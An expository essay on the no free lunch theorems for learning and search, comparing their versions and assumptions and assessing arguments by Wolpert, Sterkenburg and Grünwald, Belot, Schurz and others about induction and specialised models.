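# No Free Lunch Theorems in Arguments About AI

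## What the no free lunch theorems prove and what they assume

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about what methods for learning from data or searching for good solutions can achieve when we assume nothing about the problem. David Wolpert published the first versions, for machine learning, in the 1990s, and Cullen Schaffer published a related one in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search. Their paper had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020, as Wolpert reports in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

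People have used no free lunch theorems to argue, for example, that general intelligence is impossible or that language models must hallucinate. At least three different results go by that name, so these arguments do not all rest on the same theorem. The results differ in their assumptions and in how much follows from them.

### The vocabulary

A *learner*, or learning algorithm, is a rule that takes labelled examples and returns predictions for new inputs. A spam filter, for example, takes old emails marked as spam or not spam and predicts the labels of new emails. The *target function* is the true assignment of labels to inputs, which the learner is meant to predict. In the theorems, it can be any assignment. If an input consists of three yes-or-no features, there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. Each can have either of two labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions.

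A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible target functions, fixed before any data come in. The *uniform prior* gives each function the same probability, which is 1/256 in the small case above.

Observations alone do not single out one target function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the inputs 4, 8 and 11 are observed to have the labels 4, 8 and 11. The natural guess is that every number is its own label, so 0 has the label 0. But the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the three observations just as well and gives 0 the label 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible labels of 0.

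An *inductive bias*, rather than the data, favours the natural answer. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A learner needs such a bias because without it, it would have no basis for predicting anything it had not already observed.

One might defend the natural answer as the simpler one. *Kolmogorov complexity* is one exact measure of simplicity. An object's complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because the shortest program that prints it usually has to contain the whole record. The same is true of almost all long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of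 n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Listing the labels of a two-label target function in a fixed order turns the function into a string. Most strings have no short description, so the uniform prior puts nearly all its weight on target functions that have none. Real data are often much more compressible. However, no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every object, and that length depends on the chosen language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be read as a preference for short descriptions in some code.

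### The averaged version

Wolpert and Schaffer showed that, under a uniform prior, all learners have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) begins with a small example. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings, and each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N). Before each breakfast, a learner uses the earlier outcomes to predict the next one. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN.

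A learner has to fix in advance its prediction for the first morning, when there is no record yet, for each of the two possible records on the second morning, and for each of the four possible records on the third (TT, TN, NT and NN). That makes seven situations with two possible predictions in each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. A learner's error in a given history is the share of its three predictions that are wrong.

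One of the 128 always predicts T. Two others predict T on the first morning, and after that one predicts the previous day's outcome and the other predicts the opposite.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
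| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The learners' errors differ within rows, but every column contains the error 0 once, 1/3 three times, 2/3 three times and 1 once. The other 125 learners have the same errors in some order. This is because, for any learner, each sequence of hits and misses belongs to exactly one history. Consider the sequence hit, miss, hit. The learner's first prediction is fixed, so the first hit determines the first day's outcome. That outcome determines the second prediction, and the miss then determines the second outcome. The third outcome is determined in the same way. Of the eight possible sequences, one has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

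The average error is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2. Anyone who gives the eight histories equal probability must expect an error of 1/2 from every learner, the same as from coin tossing. Letting the learner hedge by predicting probabilities does not lower the expected error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a more cautious learner has very low or very high errors in fewer histories, but the average stays the same.

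Wolpert and Schaffer studied classification, where the learner receives a batch of labelled examples and has to label everything else. Suppose that three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) completely describe a bowl of oatmeal, which gives eight possible bowls and 256 target functions. If the training data contain six of the bowls, only four target functions agree with the data, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is right about both under one of the four functions, right about exactly one under two of them, and wrong about both under the last. Its error on the unseen bowls, averaged over the four functions, is again 1/2.

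The count is the same whichever six bowls the learner received and whatever labels they carried, so the result holds when averaged over all 256 target functions. Ebtekar and colleagues state the count in general. With n inputs, k labels and m observed inputs, exactly k^(n−m) target functions agree with the data. At any unobserved input, each label is correct under exactly k^(n−m−1) of them, so a prediction there is right with probability 1/k, whatever reasoning produced it.

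The count covers only inputs that were not in the training data. Wolpert calls the error on those inputs *off-training-set error*, and the averaged version of the theorem is about that quantity. Learning theorists normally use ordinary test error, which covers all inputs, including those in the training data, in proportion to how often they occur. The equality does not hold for ordinary test error. Suppose the eight bowls are equally frequent and six of them are in the training data. A learner that remembers the six labels and tosses a coin for each of the other two bowls has an expected ordinary error of 1/8. A learner that gives the six known bowls the wrong labels and also tosses a coin for each of the others has an expected ordinary error of 7/8. Both have an expected off-training-set error of 1/2.

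With more features, the distinction usually doesn't matter in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound by Roos and colleagues for the case where there are m yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally likely. With n training examples, the expected values of the two errors differ by at most n/2^m, which is less than one in a million for 40 features and a million examples. Roos and colleagues also showed that the two errors are often close when some inputs are much more common than others.

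Learning theorists can prove that some learners are better than others, which seems to contradict the averaged version of the theorem. Let F be a finite list of candidate rules. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on n training examples has an expected ordinary error within √(log|F| / 2n) of the best rule on the list. A learner that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes ends up within the same distance of the worst. These guarantees hold under every prior, including the uniform one, yet under the averaged version the two learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the apparent contradiction by pointing out that under the uniform prior, the best and worst rules both have an expected error very close to 1/2, however the list is chosen, so finding the best rule gains almost nothing over finding the worst.

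Wolpert's explanation is different. The guarantees fix the target function and average over possible data sets, whereas a person choosing a learner has the data and doesn't know the target function. Wolpert argues that such guarantees cannot justify a general preference for one learner on unseen inputs without an assumption about the prior. Both accounts depend heavily on the uniform prior, and whether adopting it is justified is disputed.

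The theorem extends beyond the oatmeal examples. The labels can be noisy, so that each input has its own probability of being labeled "tasty", with a uniform prior over all values of that probability between 0 and 1. The inputs can appear with any frequencies. A few non-uniform priors with a certain symmetry also give the same equality. But the error has to be a count of wrong labels, or something close to it, because the equality may fail under other ways of scoring predictions.

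### The existence version

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* contains a theorem with the same name and a different content. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out its proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, so that a computer has checked every step. It concerns tasks with two labels. Take any learner, and any training set size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a probability distribution over labelled inputs with two properties:

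- some function labels these inputs without any error;
- the learner, given m examples drawn from the distribution, has an error of at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7.

Error here means ordinary test error. The first property guarantees that the problem is learnable, since another learner succeeds on it. A trivial example of such a learner is one that ignores the data and always returns the correct function.

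The proof starts from a set C of 2m inputs, all equally likely, and considers every possible way of labelling C. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of C unobserved. For any unobserved input, the labellings can be sorted into pairs that differ only at that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data and hence the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other. So the learner is wrong about that input for exactly half of the labellings. This holds for every unobserved input, and these make up at least half of C, so the learner's error averaged over all labellings is at least 1/4. Since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, the expected error is 1/4 or more for at least one labelling.

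The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from the last step, which turns an expected error into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error never exceeds 1, and it is below 1/8 with probability 1 − p, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

This is a mild failure, since a learner that fails in this sense may well be right about four inputs in five. The bound is higher when the training data cover less of the possible inputs. If there are at least k times as many inputs as training examples, the learner's expected error on some problem is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 10, that is 0.45.

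The proof of the existence version averages over all labellings with equal weight, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. The theorem itself involves no probability distribution over target functions, so rejecting the uniform prior is not an objection to it.

The trade-off is a much weaker conclusion. Under the averaged version, learners are equal, whereas the existence version shows only that each learner has at least one problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. It does not establish how many such problems there are or whether anyone will ever meet one, nor does it imply that the two learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Gordon Belot that illustrate this for the prediction of endless sequences of zeros and ones. For each computable prediction rule in Belot's setting, there is another that performs well wherever the first does,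 and in further cases too. Some learners in this setting are therefore strictly better than others, although there is no best one.

For every learner there is a problem on which it fails, but the problem may differ from learner to learner, and there need not be one on which they all fail. The theorem also assumes that every labelling is possible. If the target function is known to come from a finite list, a single learner can do well on every function on the list, given enough examples.

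The averaged and existence versions also both assume that a learner is a fixed rule for turning data into predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take a second input, a model that the user chooses for the task. The theorems apply to such a method only when it is combined with a particular model.

### The search version

Search differs from learning in that the method chooses its own data. A search method looks for a good point in some space of candidates, say a short route among all possible routes. An *objective function* gives every point a value, and the method finds out the value of a point only by evaluating it. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume that both the number of points and the number of possible values are finite. Their theorem is that, averaged over all objective functions, all search methods that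 never revisit a point perform equally. In symbols, for any two methods a and b, any number of evaluations m and any sequence d of m values,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over all objective functions f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces the values d in its first m evaluations of f. Since the sequences of values come out equally often, any measure of performance that depends only on those values comes out equal too. One consequence is that a method which climbs towards higher values is on average no better at finding the maximum than one which descends.

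A space with four points is enough to show how this works. If each point has the value 0 or 1, there are 16 possible objective functions. A method may visit the points in a fixed order or choose each new point based on the values found so far. Either way, each of the 16 possible sequences of four values occurs under exactly one objective function, because the method and the sequence together determine the value at every point. Averaged over all 16 functions, therefore, no method finds a 1 faster than another.

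The theorem is limited in several ways. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations and ignore running time. Many practical methods revisit points, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) argues that such methods fall outside the theorem, though adding a memory of visited points usually brings them back in. The theorem also doesn't cover techniques that exploit the inner workings of a problem. Wolpert and Macready give the example of branch and bound, which relies on the costs of partly built solutions. Finally, two methods can have the same average even if one beats the other badly on a few functions and loses narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction, and it matters to anyone who fears bad losses.

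The original theorem is about the set of all objective functions, which nobody faces in practice. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed which smaller sets it also holds for. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if rearranging any function's values among the points, in any way, always gives a function in the set. When all functions in a set are equally likely, search methods that never revisit a point perform equally well on that set if and only if it is closed under permutation.

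The four-point space can illustrate both a set that meets the condition and one that doesn't. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint take the four functions that have the value 1 at exactly one point. This set is closed because shuffling only moves the 1 to another point. Every method needs one, two, three and four evaluations to find the 1 in the four functions, in some order, so every method averages 2.5. Adding a fifth function that has the value 1 at both A and B means the set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could turn that function into one with the value 1 at A and C, which is not in the set. A method that searches in the order A, B, C, D now needs 2.2 evaluations on average to find a 1, while a method that searches in the reverse order needs 2.6.

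Closed sets are rare, as Igel and Toussaint showed in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. Shuffling never changes how many points have a given value, and it can turn any function into any other with the same tally, so a closed set contains either all the functions with a given tally or none of them. On the four-point space there are five tallies (from no 1s to four), so 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 nonempty sets of functions are closed. With eight points, the same formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, a fraction of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

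This figure is not decisive, because practical problems don't come from drawing sets of functions at random, and the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint recognised this and added a better argument. In most practical problems some points are neighbours, such as two routes that differ in a single turn, and the value does not jump by the largest possible amount from one neighbour to the next. Any set of functions with such a limit on steepness is not closed, because shuffling a function's values could put the highest and lowest side by side and break the limit. A limit on the number of local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours, has the same effect. Such limits are very plausible for most of what people optimise.

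Wolpert and Macready observed that their theorem also holds for some non-uniform priors, which make some functions more likely than others. One example is a prior that draws the value of every point independently from the same distribution. Igel and Toussaint later showed that all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. If one picks the probabilities at random, the chance of meeting that condition is zero.

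When the condition fails, some method does better than some other on some measure. That is all one learns. The advantage may be minute, and the failure of the condition gives no hint as to which method has it, which is why Igel and Toussaint speak of a "free appetizer" and not of a free lunch. Wolpert and Macready have a formula that shows what it depends on. The probability that method a produces the values d is

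P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f),

where P(f) is the prior probability of the objective function f. The first factor describes the method and contains nothing about the world, and for the second factor it is the other way round. A method does well to the extent that the two match. Wolpert and Macready conclude that it is not enough for the real world to have structure. Somebody must know what the structure is and choose the method accordingly, if the structure is to justify the choice.

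### Questions to put to an argument that cites the theorems

The differences between the versions suggest how to examine any argument that rests on one of them.

1. Which version does the argument use? A claim that no learner is better than any other needs the averaged version. For the claim that every learner fails at something the existence version is enough. A claim about optimisation, or about a system that looks for improved designs, would have to use the search version and accept its restriction to methods that never revisit a point.

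2. What does the theorem average or quantify over? It may be all target functions with equal weight, or all objective functions in a closed set. In the existence version it is a single problem, chosen to suit the learner after the learner is fixed.

3. Does the real setting match? Here one has to look at the *task distribution*, that is, the probabilities with which problems or inputs actually arise, and ask whether it has anything like the symmetry that the averaged and search versions require. For the existence version the thing to check is whether every labelling is really possible. It also matters whether the errors in question occur on inputs outside the training data.

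4. Does the conclusion follow? An argument can apply a theorem correctly and still overreach. From the fact that a learner must fail on some problem it does not follow that it will fail on the problem somebody intends to give it, and from the fact that no method is best at everything it does not follow that no method is very good at a great many things.

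## Wolpert's claim that no learning algorithm is better than another a priori

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, argued from the averaged version of the theorem that, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other in equally many situations, if the situations are suitably weighted. "A priori" here means before seeing any data and without assuming anything about the world. If the claim is right, mathematics alone cannot justify the standard methods of machine learning over absurd ones.

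### Cross-validation and its opposite

Practitioners often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation. They set aside part of the training data, train every candidate on the rest, and count its mistakes on the part they set aside. They repeat this with other parts and pick the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation is the same procedure, except that they pick the candidate with the most mistakes.

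Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite learners. One chooses from the list by cross-validation, and the other by anti-cross-validation, which selects the learner with the highest cross-validation error. Because the list is fixed, each scientist follows a fixed rule that turns data into predictions. The theorem applies to any such rule, so under a uniform prior both scientists have the same expected off-training-set error.

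We can check this with the eight bowls of oatmeal from the previous section. Let the list contain two rules that Wolpert (2021) uses for a similar purpose in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. The majority rule gives every unseen bowl the label that was more common in the training data, and the anti-majority rule gives it the less common one. Suppose the training data contain six bowls, all tasty. If we set aside one bowl at a time, the majority rule labels all six correctly and the anti-majority rule labels all six incorrectly. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority rule and predicts that the last two bowls are tasty, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority rule and predicts that neither is. If both are tasty, the first scientist makes no mistakes and the second makes two. If neither is, the first makes two and the second makes none. If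 only one is, each makes one mistake. Counting the four possibilities equally, the scientists make the same number of mistakes on average.

Hardly anyone would bet with the second scientist, and Wolpert doesn't suggest that they should. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, he says explicitly in the introduction to the 1996 paper that he is not claiming that algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world". The paper is about what one can formally prove without assumptions about the target function. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, since scientists also judge a theory by data collected after they formulated it. Scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or simple hypotheses, but nobody disputes the assumption behind testing on held-out data, although it is very hard to write down as a prior.

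Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to argue that cross-validation is no exception to the theorem. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that a stricter form of cross-validation gives the expected results on simple examples. Neither finding settles the general question, because both sides can accept that a method does well on some problems and badly on others.

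The equivalence depends on how one scores predictions. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance between prediction and label. Under the uniform prior, a learner that always predicts 1/2 has an expected penalty of 1/4, while one that always predicts either 0 or 1 has an expected penalty of 1/2. Wolpert acknowledged such a priori differences in a 1995 working paper. But a learner that always predicts 1/2 ignores the data, so its advantage does not support learning from experience.

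### The connection with Hume

The philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't justify it, because a future unlike the past involves no contradiction. Experience doesn't either, because arguing from past success to future success already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald place the theorems in the first half of this argument, which is about logic. Wolpert illustrates the connection by treating the set-up of an experiment as the input, its outcome as the label and the laws of physics as the target function. Two universes can agree on every experiment done so far and differ on all the others. If one scientist's theories predict new experiments better in some set of universes, another scientist's theories will do better in the remaining ones, and neither scientist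 can tell from existing observations which set they are in.

Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". It is more radical because Hume relied only on the possibility that induction fails, whereas Wolpert adds that the failures balance the successes. This added claim requires a way of weighting the possibilities, and critics attacked it on that point.

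### The dispute over the uniform prior

The computer scientists Rao, Gordon and Spears made the main objection in 1995, in response to Schaffer's version of the theorem. They wrote that a uniform prior is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If the oatmeal has been tasty on 1,000 mornings in a row, exactly two histories of 1,001 mornings fit that record, one ending with a tasty bowl and the other with a bad one. The uniform prior makes them equally likely, so the probability of a tasty bowl tomorrow is still 1/2, as it was before the first morning. A person who holds this prior is therefore certain that the past is no guide to the future, rather than undecided about it.

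This is not the only prior that could be called uniform. Another gives equal probability to each possible *number* of tasty bowls, as followers of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace do. For three mornings, that number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The histories TTT and NNN then have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. With these weights, the learner from the previous section that predicts the same as yesterday has an expected error of 7/18, or about 0.39. The one that predicts the opposite of yesterday has an expected error of 11/18, or about 0.61. So treating all possibilities alike can yield either Wolpert's equality or a preference for induction, depending on whether the possibilities are histories or numbers of tasty bowls.

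Wolpert had an answer to this kind of objection. As with search, it is not enough to say that the real world is non-uniform, because a non-uniform prior can favour a bad learner as easily as a good one. Critics would have to name a particular prior and defend it. (Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with short programs, amounts to one such choice.) Wolpert also proved a version of the theorem in which one averages over priors. With K target functions, a prior π is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1. If we average uniformly over all such lists, symmetry gives every function the same average probability, 1/K. Writing E(f) for a learner's expected error on the function f, we get

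average over π of Σ_f π(f) E(f) = (1/K) Σ_f E(f).

The right-hand side is the expected error under the uniform prior, which is the same for every learner. A learner that beats another under some priors must therefore do correspondingly worse under others. Wolpert concluded in 1996 that the uniform prior is "the average case (!)" and that anyone who uses a particular learner has the burden of showing that the true prior is one under which it does better than chance.

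Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the objection to a uniform prior over target functions also applies to averaging over priors, since Wolpert gives no reason for weighting all priors equally. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, makes the same point, and the formula above supports it. The average over priors affects the result only through the mean prior, which is uniform, so anyone who rejected the uniform prior over target functions has just as much reason to reject the equal weighting of priors.

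Wolpert objects that critics misread the theorems, which use the uniform average as a mathematical tool and do not assume that it describes the universe or our ignorance of it. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it weakens the equivalence claim. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, Wolpert had made a more modest claim in 1992, that because we can't rule out a random universe a priori, we can't work out how to generalise from a priori reasoning alone. Unlike that conclusion, the claim that there are *as many* situations, or as many priors, on one side as on the other requires a weighting.

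A stronger result than the 1992 formulation also holds without a prior: any two learners have the same total expected off-training-set error, summed over all target functions. So if one learner has a lower error on some function, the other must have a lower error on another. But, as with search methods, a few large wins can offset many narrow losses, so even this result doesn't make the two learners equivalent in any sense that would matter to someone choosing between them.

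Who bears the burden of proof is a harder question. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and other computer scientists have called a non-uniform distribution of problems a basic assumption of machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics conceded too much. The critics' evidence for regularities comes from past observation, so their defense of the assumption is circular in the way Hume described. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view, they should have asked Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution, or indeed any distribution over learning situations. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, most philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating a uniform distribution as a neutral expression of ignorance. If they are physical chances, someone would have to explain what process generates learning problems with those chances.

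Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that the a priori equivalence of learning algorithms is a substantive claim, and that anyone who makes it must justify the weighting behind it. But rebutting that claim does not by itself give a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite.

### What can be shown without any prior

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) avoids the dispute by proving results that need no probability distribution over problems. A learner predicts each digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones before seeing it. In the simplest case, it succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

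Every learner has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite prediction. If a learner is always right from some point in a sequence onward, its twin is always wrong from that point, so the two never succeed on the same sequence. Up to this point, this resembles Wolpert's picture.

The difference lies in Belot's other result, that every learner is inferior to some other learner. To prove this, take a learner and any sequence s on which it fails. The new learner starts by copying the old one, and after each mistake it switches between copying the old learner and predicting as if the sequence were s. If the old learner would eventually always be right, the new one makes only finitely many mistakes, because it can switch away from the old learner only when the old learner is wrong. The same reasoning applies if the sequence is s. The new learner therefore succeeds wherever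 the old one did, and on s as well. This can't happen under Wolpert's measure, which counts every mistake, whereas Belot's criterion ignores any finite number of early mistakes.

Belot also compares the number of successes and failures. After a learner's last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. A finite opening stretch therefore fixes each sequence on which it succeeds, and there are only countably many such stretches (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). There are uncountably many endless sequences, so the failures far outnumber the successes. Under a looser standard that allows mistakes if they become vanishingly rare, a learner succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still a negligible part of all sequences in a topological sense.

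These results show the size of the set of sequences on which a learner fails. They do not show how often it will fail, because the size of a set is different from the chance of encountering one of its members. In Belot's results, every finite record also has some continuation that the learner would predict perfectly.

### Justification relative to a model

Even if no learner succeeds everywhere, we can still ask whether a method makes good use of the assumptions it is given. Sterkenburg and Grünwald base their positive proposal on this question. They start from the fact that many standard methods take a model as well as data. The model may be a list of candidate rules, a prior or, for cross-validation, a list of learners to choose from. It contains the inductive bias, and the method can then be justified relative to whatever model it is given.

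For cross-validation, they prove this in a simplified form. One trains m learners on the first half of n examples and chooses the one with the fewest mistakes on the second half. The expected error of the chosen rule is at most

(lowest expected error among the m learners) + √(ln m / n).

With 100 learners and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 0.021. Anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the *worst* learner on the list. If one learner has an error of 5% and another has 45%, cross-validation is clearly the better choice, and we can conclude this without assuming any prior over target functions. The averaged version of the claim still holds, as before, because under the uniform prior all the errors on the list would be close to 50%.

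Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the objection that cross-validation is itself biased, since it assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. But they trace this bias to an assumption that is already part of the learning problem, that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, trusting the evidence is provably the better policy. The guarantee is less useful where the assumption fails, for instance when spammers change their methods in response to a spam filter.

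The model also needs a justification. It may rest on earlier findings, which rested on further assumptions, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that every inference needs. The second claim does not follow from the first. Without a single assumption behind all induction, the justification need not be circular, but it leads to a regress. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) turns this regress into a "meta-level no-free-lunch" argument that somebody also had to choose the procedure for deciding whether a formal framework is adequate. The paper concedes that this argument goes beyond the formal scope of the theorems, so it depends on Hume's regress and gets no support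 from the mathematics.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz has proposed a way to stop the regress, most fully in the 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. Schurz aims to prove that a certain method is the best available choice whatever happens, rather than that induction will work.

Suppose that in each round, N methods each predict the next outcome, which will be 0 or 1, with a number between 0 and 1. A method's loss in that round is the distance between its prediction and the outcome. A *meta-inductive* method predicts a weighted average of all N predictions, giving more weight to methods with lower past losses. Copying only the current leader could fail, because two methods could take turns in the lead, each starting to predict badly as soon as it is copied.

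Computer scientists study such methods under the name of online learning under expert advice. One weighting rule gives a method with total past loss L the weight e^(−ηL), where η is a small positive number. The proof of its guarantee follows the sum of all weights. The sum starts at N, and after T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), where L* is the loss of the best method, because that method's weight is part of the sum. On the other hand, a round in which the weighted average has the loss ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), by an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding. If the weighted average has the total loss L̂, it follows that

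L̂ − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Choosing η to minimize the right-hand side makes it √(T ln N / 2), which bounds the difference in losses, called the *regret*. With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or 1.1% per round. The proof requires no assumptions about the outcomes, so the bound holds on every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary.

Schurz then argues on empirical grounds that a meta-inductivist should now rely mainly on methods that extrapolate observed patterns, because they have the better record so far. He hopes to escape Hume's circle by using the theorem, rather than a previous induction, to justify following the record.

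The guarantee is consistent with the averaged version of the theorem, even though it looks like a free lunch. Under the uniform prior, every method has an expected loss of 5,000 in 10,000 rounds, including the weighted average. The best of ten methods, picked with hindsight, will usually do slightly better by luck, but its expected loss is no lower than about 4,893, so a meta-inductivist has almost nothing to gain. On sequences where one of the ten has a loss of 4,000 or less, the weighted average is guaranteed a loss of at most about 4,107. But fewer than one sequence in 10^85 is like this, and tiny extra losses on other sequences cancel the gain in the average. Schurz points out that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats an inferior method in the long run, although there are uncountably many of them. He sees no reason to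 dismiss those worlds in advance, since they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed.

Wolpert accepts the regret bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. However one combines the methods, the loss averaged over all target functions remains 1/2 per round. The bounds establish only a head-to-head advantage, of the kind that Wolpert and Macready found among search methods. Such an advantage has no value in conventional Bayesian decision theory, which ranks methods by expected loss. Wolpert therefore calls Schurz's argument "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed". He adds that the bounds mean little for actual science, where researchers compare only a few theories and rarely switch between them.

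Wolpert also constructs an opposite for any meta-inductive method and shows that, under some prior, the opposite method beats chance and the original does not. Schurz agrees but replies that the guarantee covered only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Once the opposite method is added to the pool, the guarantee covers it too. In the example above, adding an eleventh method raises the maximum regret from about 107 to about 109.

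A weakness of Wolpert's appeal to Bayesian decision theory is that expected loss is defined only relative to a prior, and Wolpert recommends none. Someone who has no prior can't compare expected losses, and may reasonably want a method that never does much worse than the best one available. The regret bound gives such a person a reason to use meta-induction.

This achieves less than solving Hume's problem, though. If all ten methods do no better than guessing, neither will their weighted average. The guarantee also depends on keeping the pool small. If one tries to avoid any bias by including a method for every possible sequence of T predictions, then N = 2^T and the bound on the regret becomes about 0.59T. The guarantee is then worthless, because always predicting 1/2 gives a regret of at most 0.5T.

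A meta-inductivist therefore also has an inductive bias, in the choice of which methods to draw on. The existence version is enough to prove that a learner that uses data alone must have an inductive bias, and that on some problems this bias will make it fail while another learner succeeds. This part of Wolpert's position survives all the objections.

The bias can be hard to identify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that deep learning fits their account badly, because a large neural network can represent almost any continuous function and so excludes very little. Much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find comparatively simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Here the user hasn't stated the assumption that makes learning possible, so researchers have to work it out from the method's behaviour.

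## The claim that every problem needs its own specialised model

A learner needs an inductive bias to predict anything it has not observed. Many researchers draw the stronger conclusion from the no free lunch theorems that each field needs a learner with assumptions made for that field. In *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*, for example, Maier, Köstler and colleagues (2021) start from the averaged version of the theorems. They argue that anyone who claims one classifier is better than another must know something about the distribution of target functions, which they equate with knowing "the target application". They infer that successful models encode knowledge about their application.

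Maier and colleagues recommend known operator learning. Engineers take operations they already understand, such as the geometry by which a scanner projects a body onto a detector, and put them into a neural network as fixed parts. Training adjusts only the rest. The researchers give good reasons for doing this. Each known operation lowers an upper bound on the network's error, and a network with fewer adjustable parts usually needs fewer training examples. But these reasons don't depend on a no free lunch theorem.

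Maier and colleagues also report the opposite view, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argues that engineers mix their own knowledge into learning systems when computing power is scarce, and that general methods overtake these hybrids once computing power is plentiful.

### From one bias to many

The weak step in the argument is from "the distribution of target functions" to "the target application". A prior can cover many applications. If the target functions in radiology, banking and speech recognition share a feature, a learner biased towards that feature can beat chance in all three fields. The averaged version implies that a learner needs some bias, but not that it needs a different one in each field. The existence version doesn't imply that either, because the problem on which a learner fails may not occur in any field.

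A general learner's guarantee can be almost as strong as a specialist's. Suppose that each of 1,000 fields has its own list of 1,000 candidate rules, and that some rule on each list predicts well in that field. A specialist learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes from its own field's list. With 10,000 training examples, the guarantee from the first section puts its expected error within √(ln 1,000 / 20,000), or 1.9 percentage points, of the best rule on the list. A generalist doesn't know which field the data come from, so it picks from all the lists, a million rules in total. Its expected error is within √(ln 1,000,000 / 20,000), or 2.6 points, of the best of them. A single bias, in favour of these million rules over all others, therefore serves every field with a guarantee less than one point weaker.

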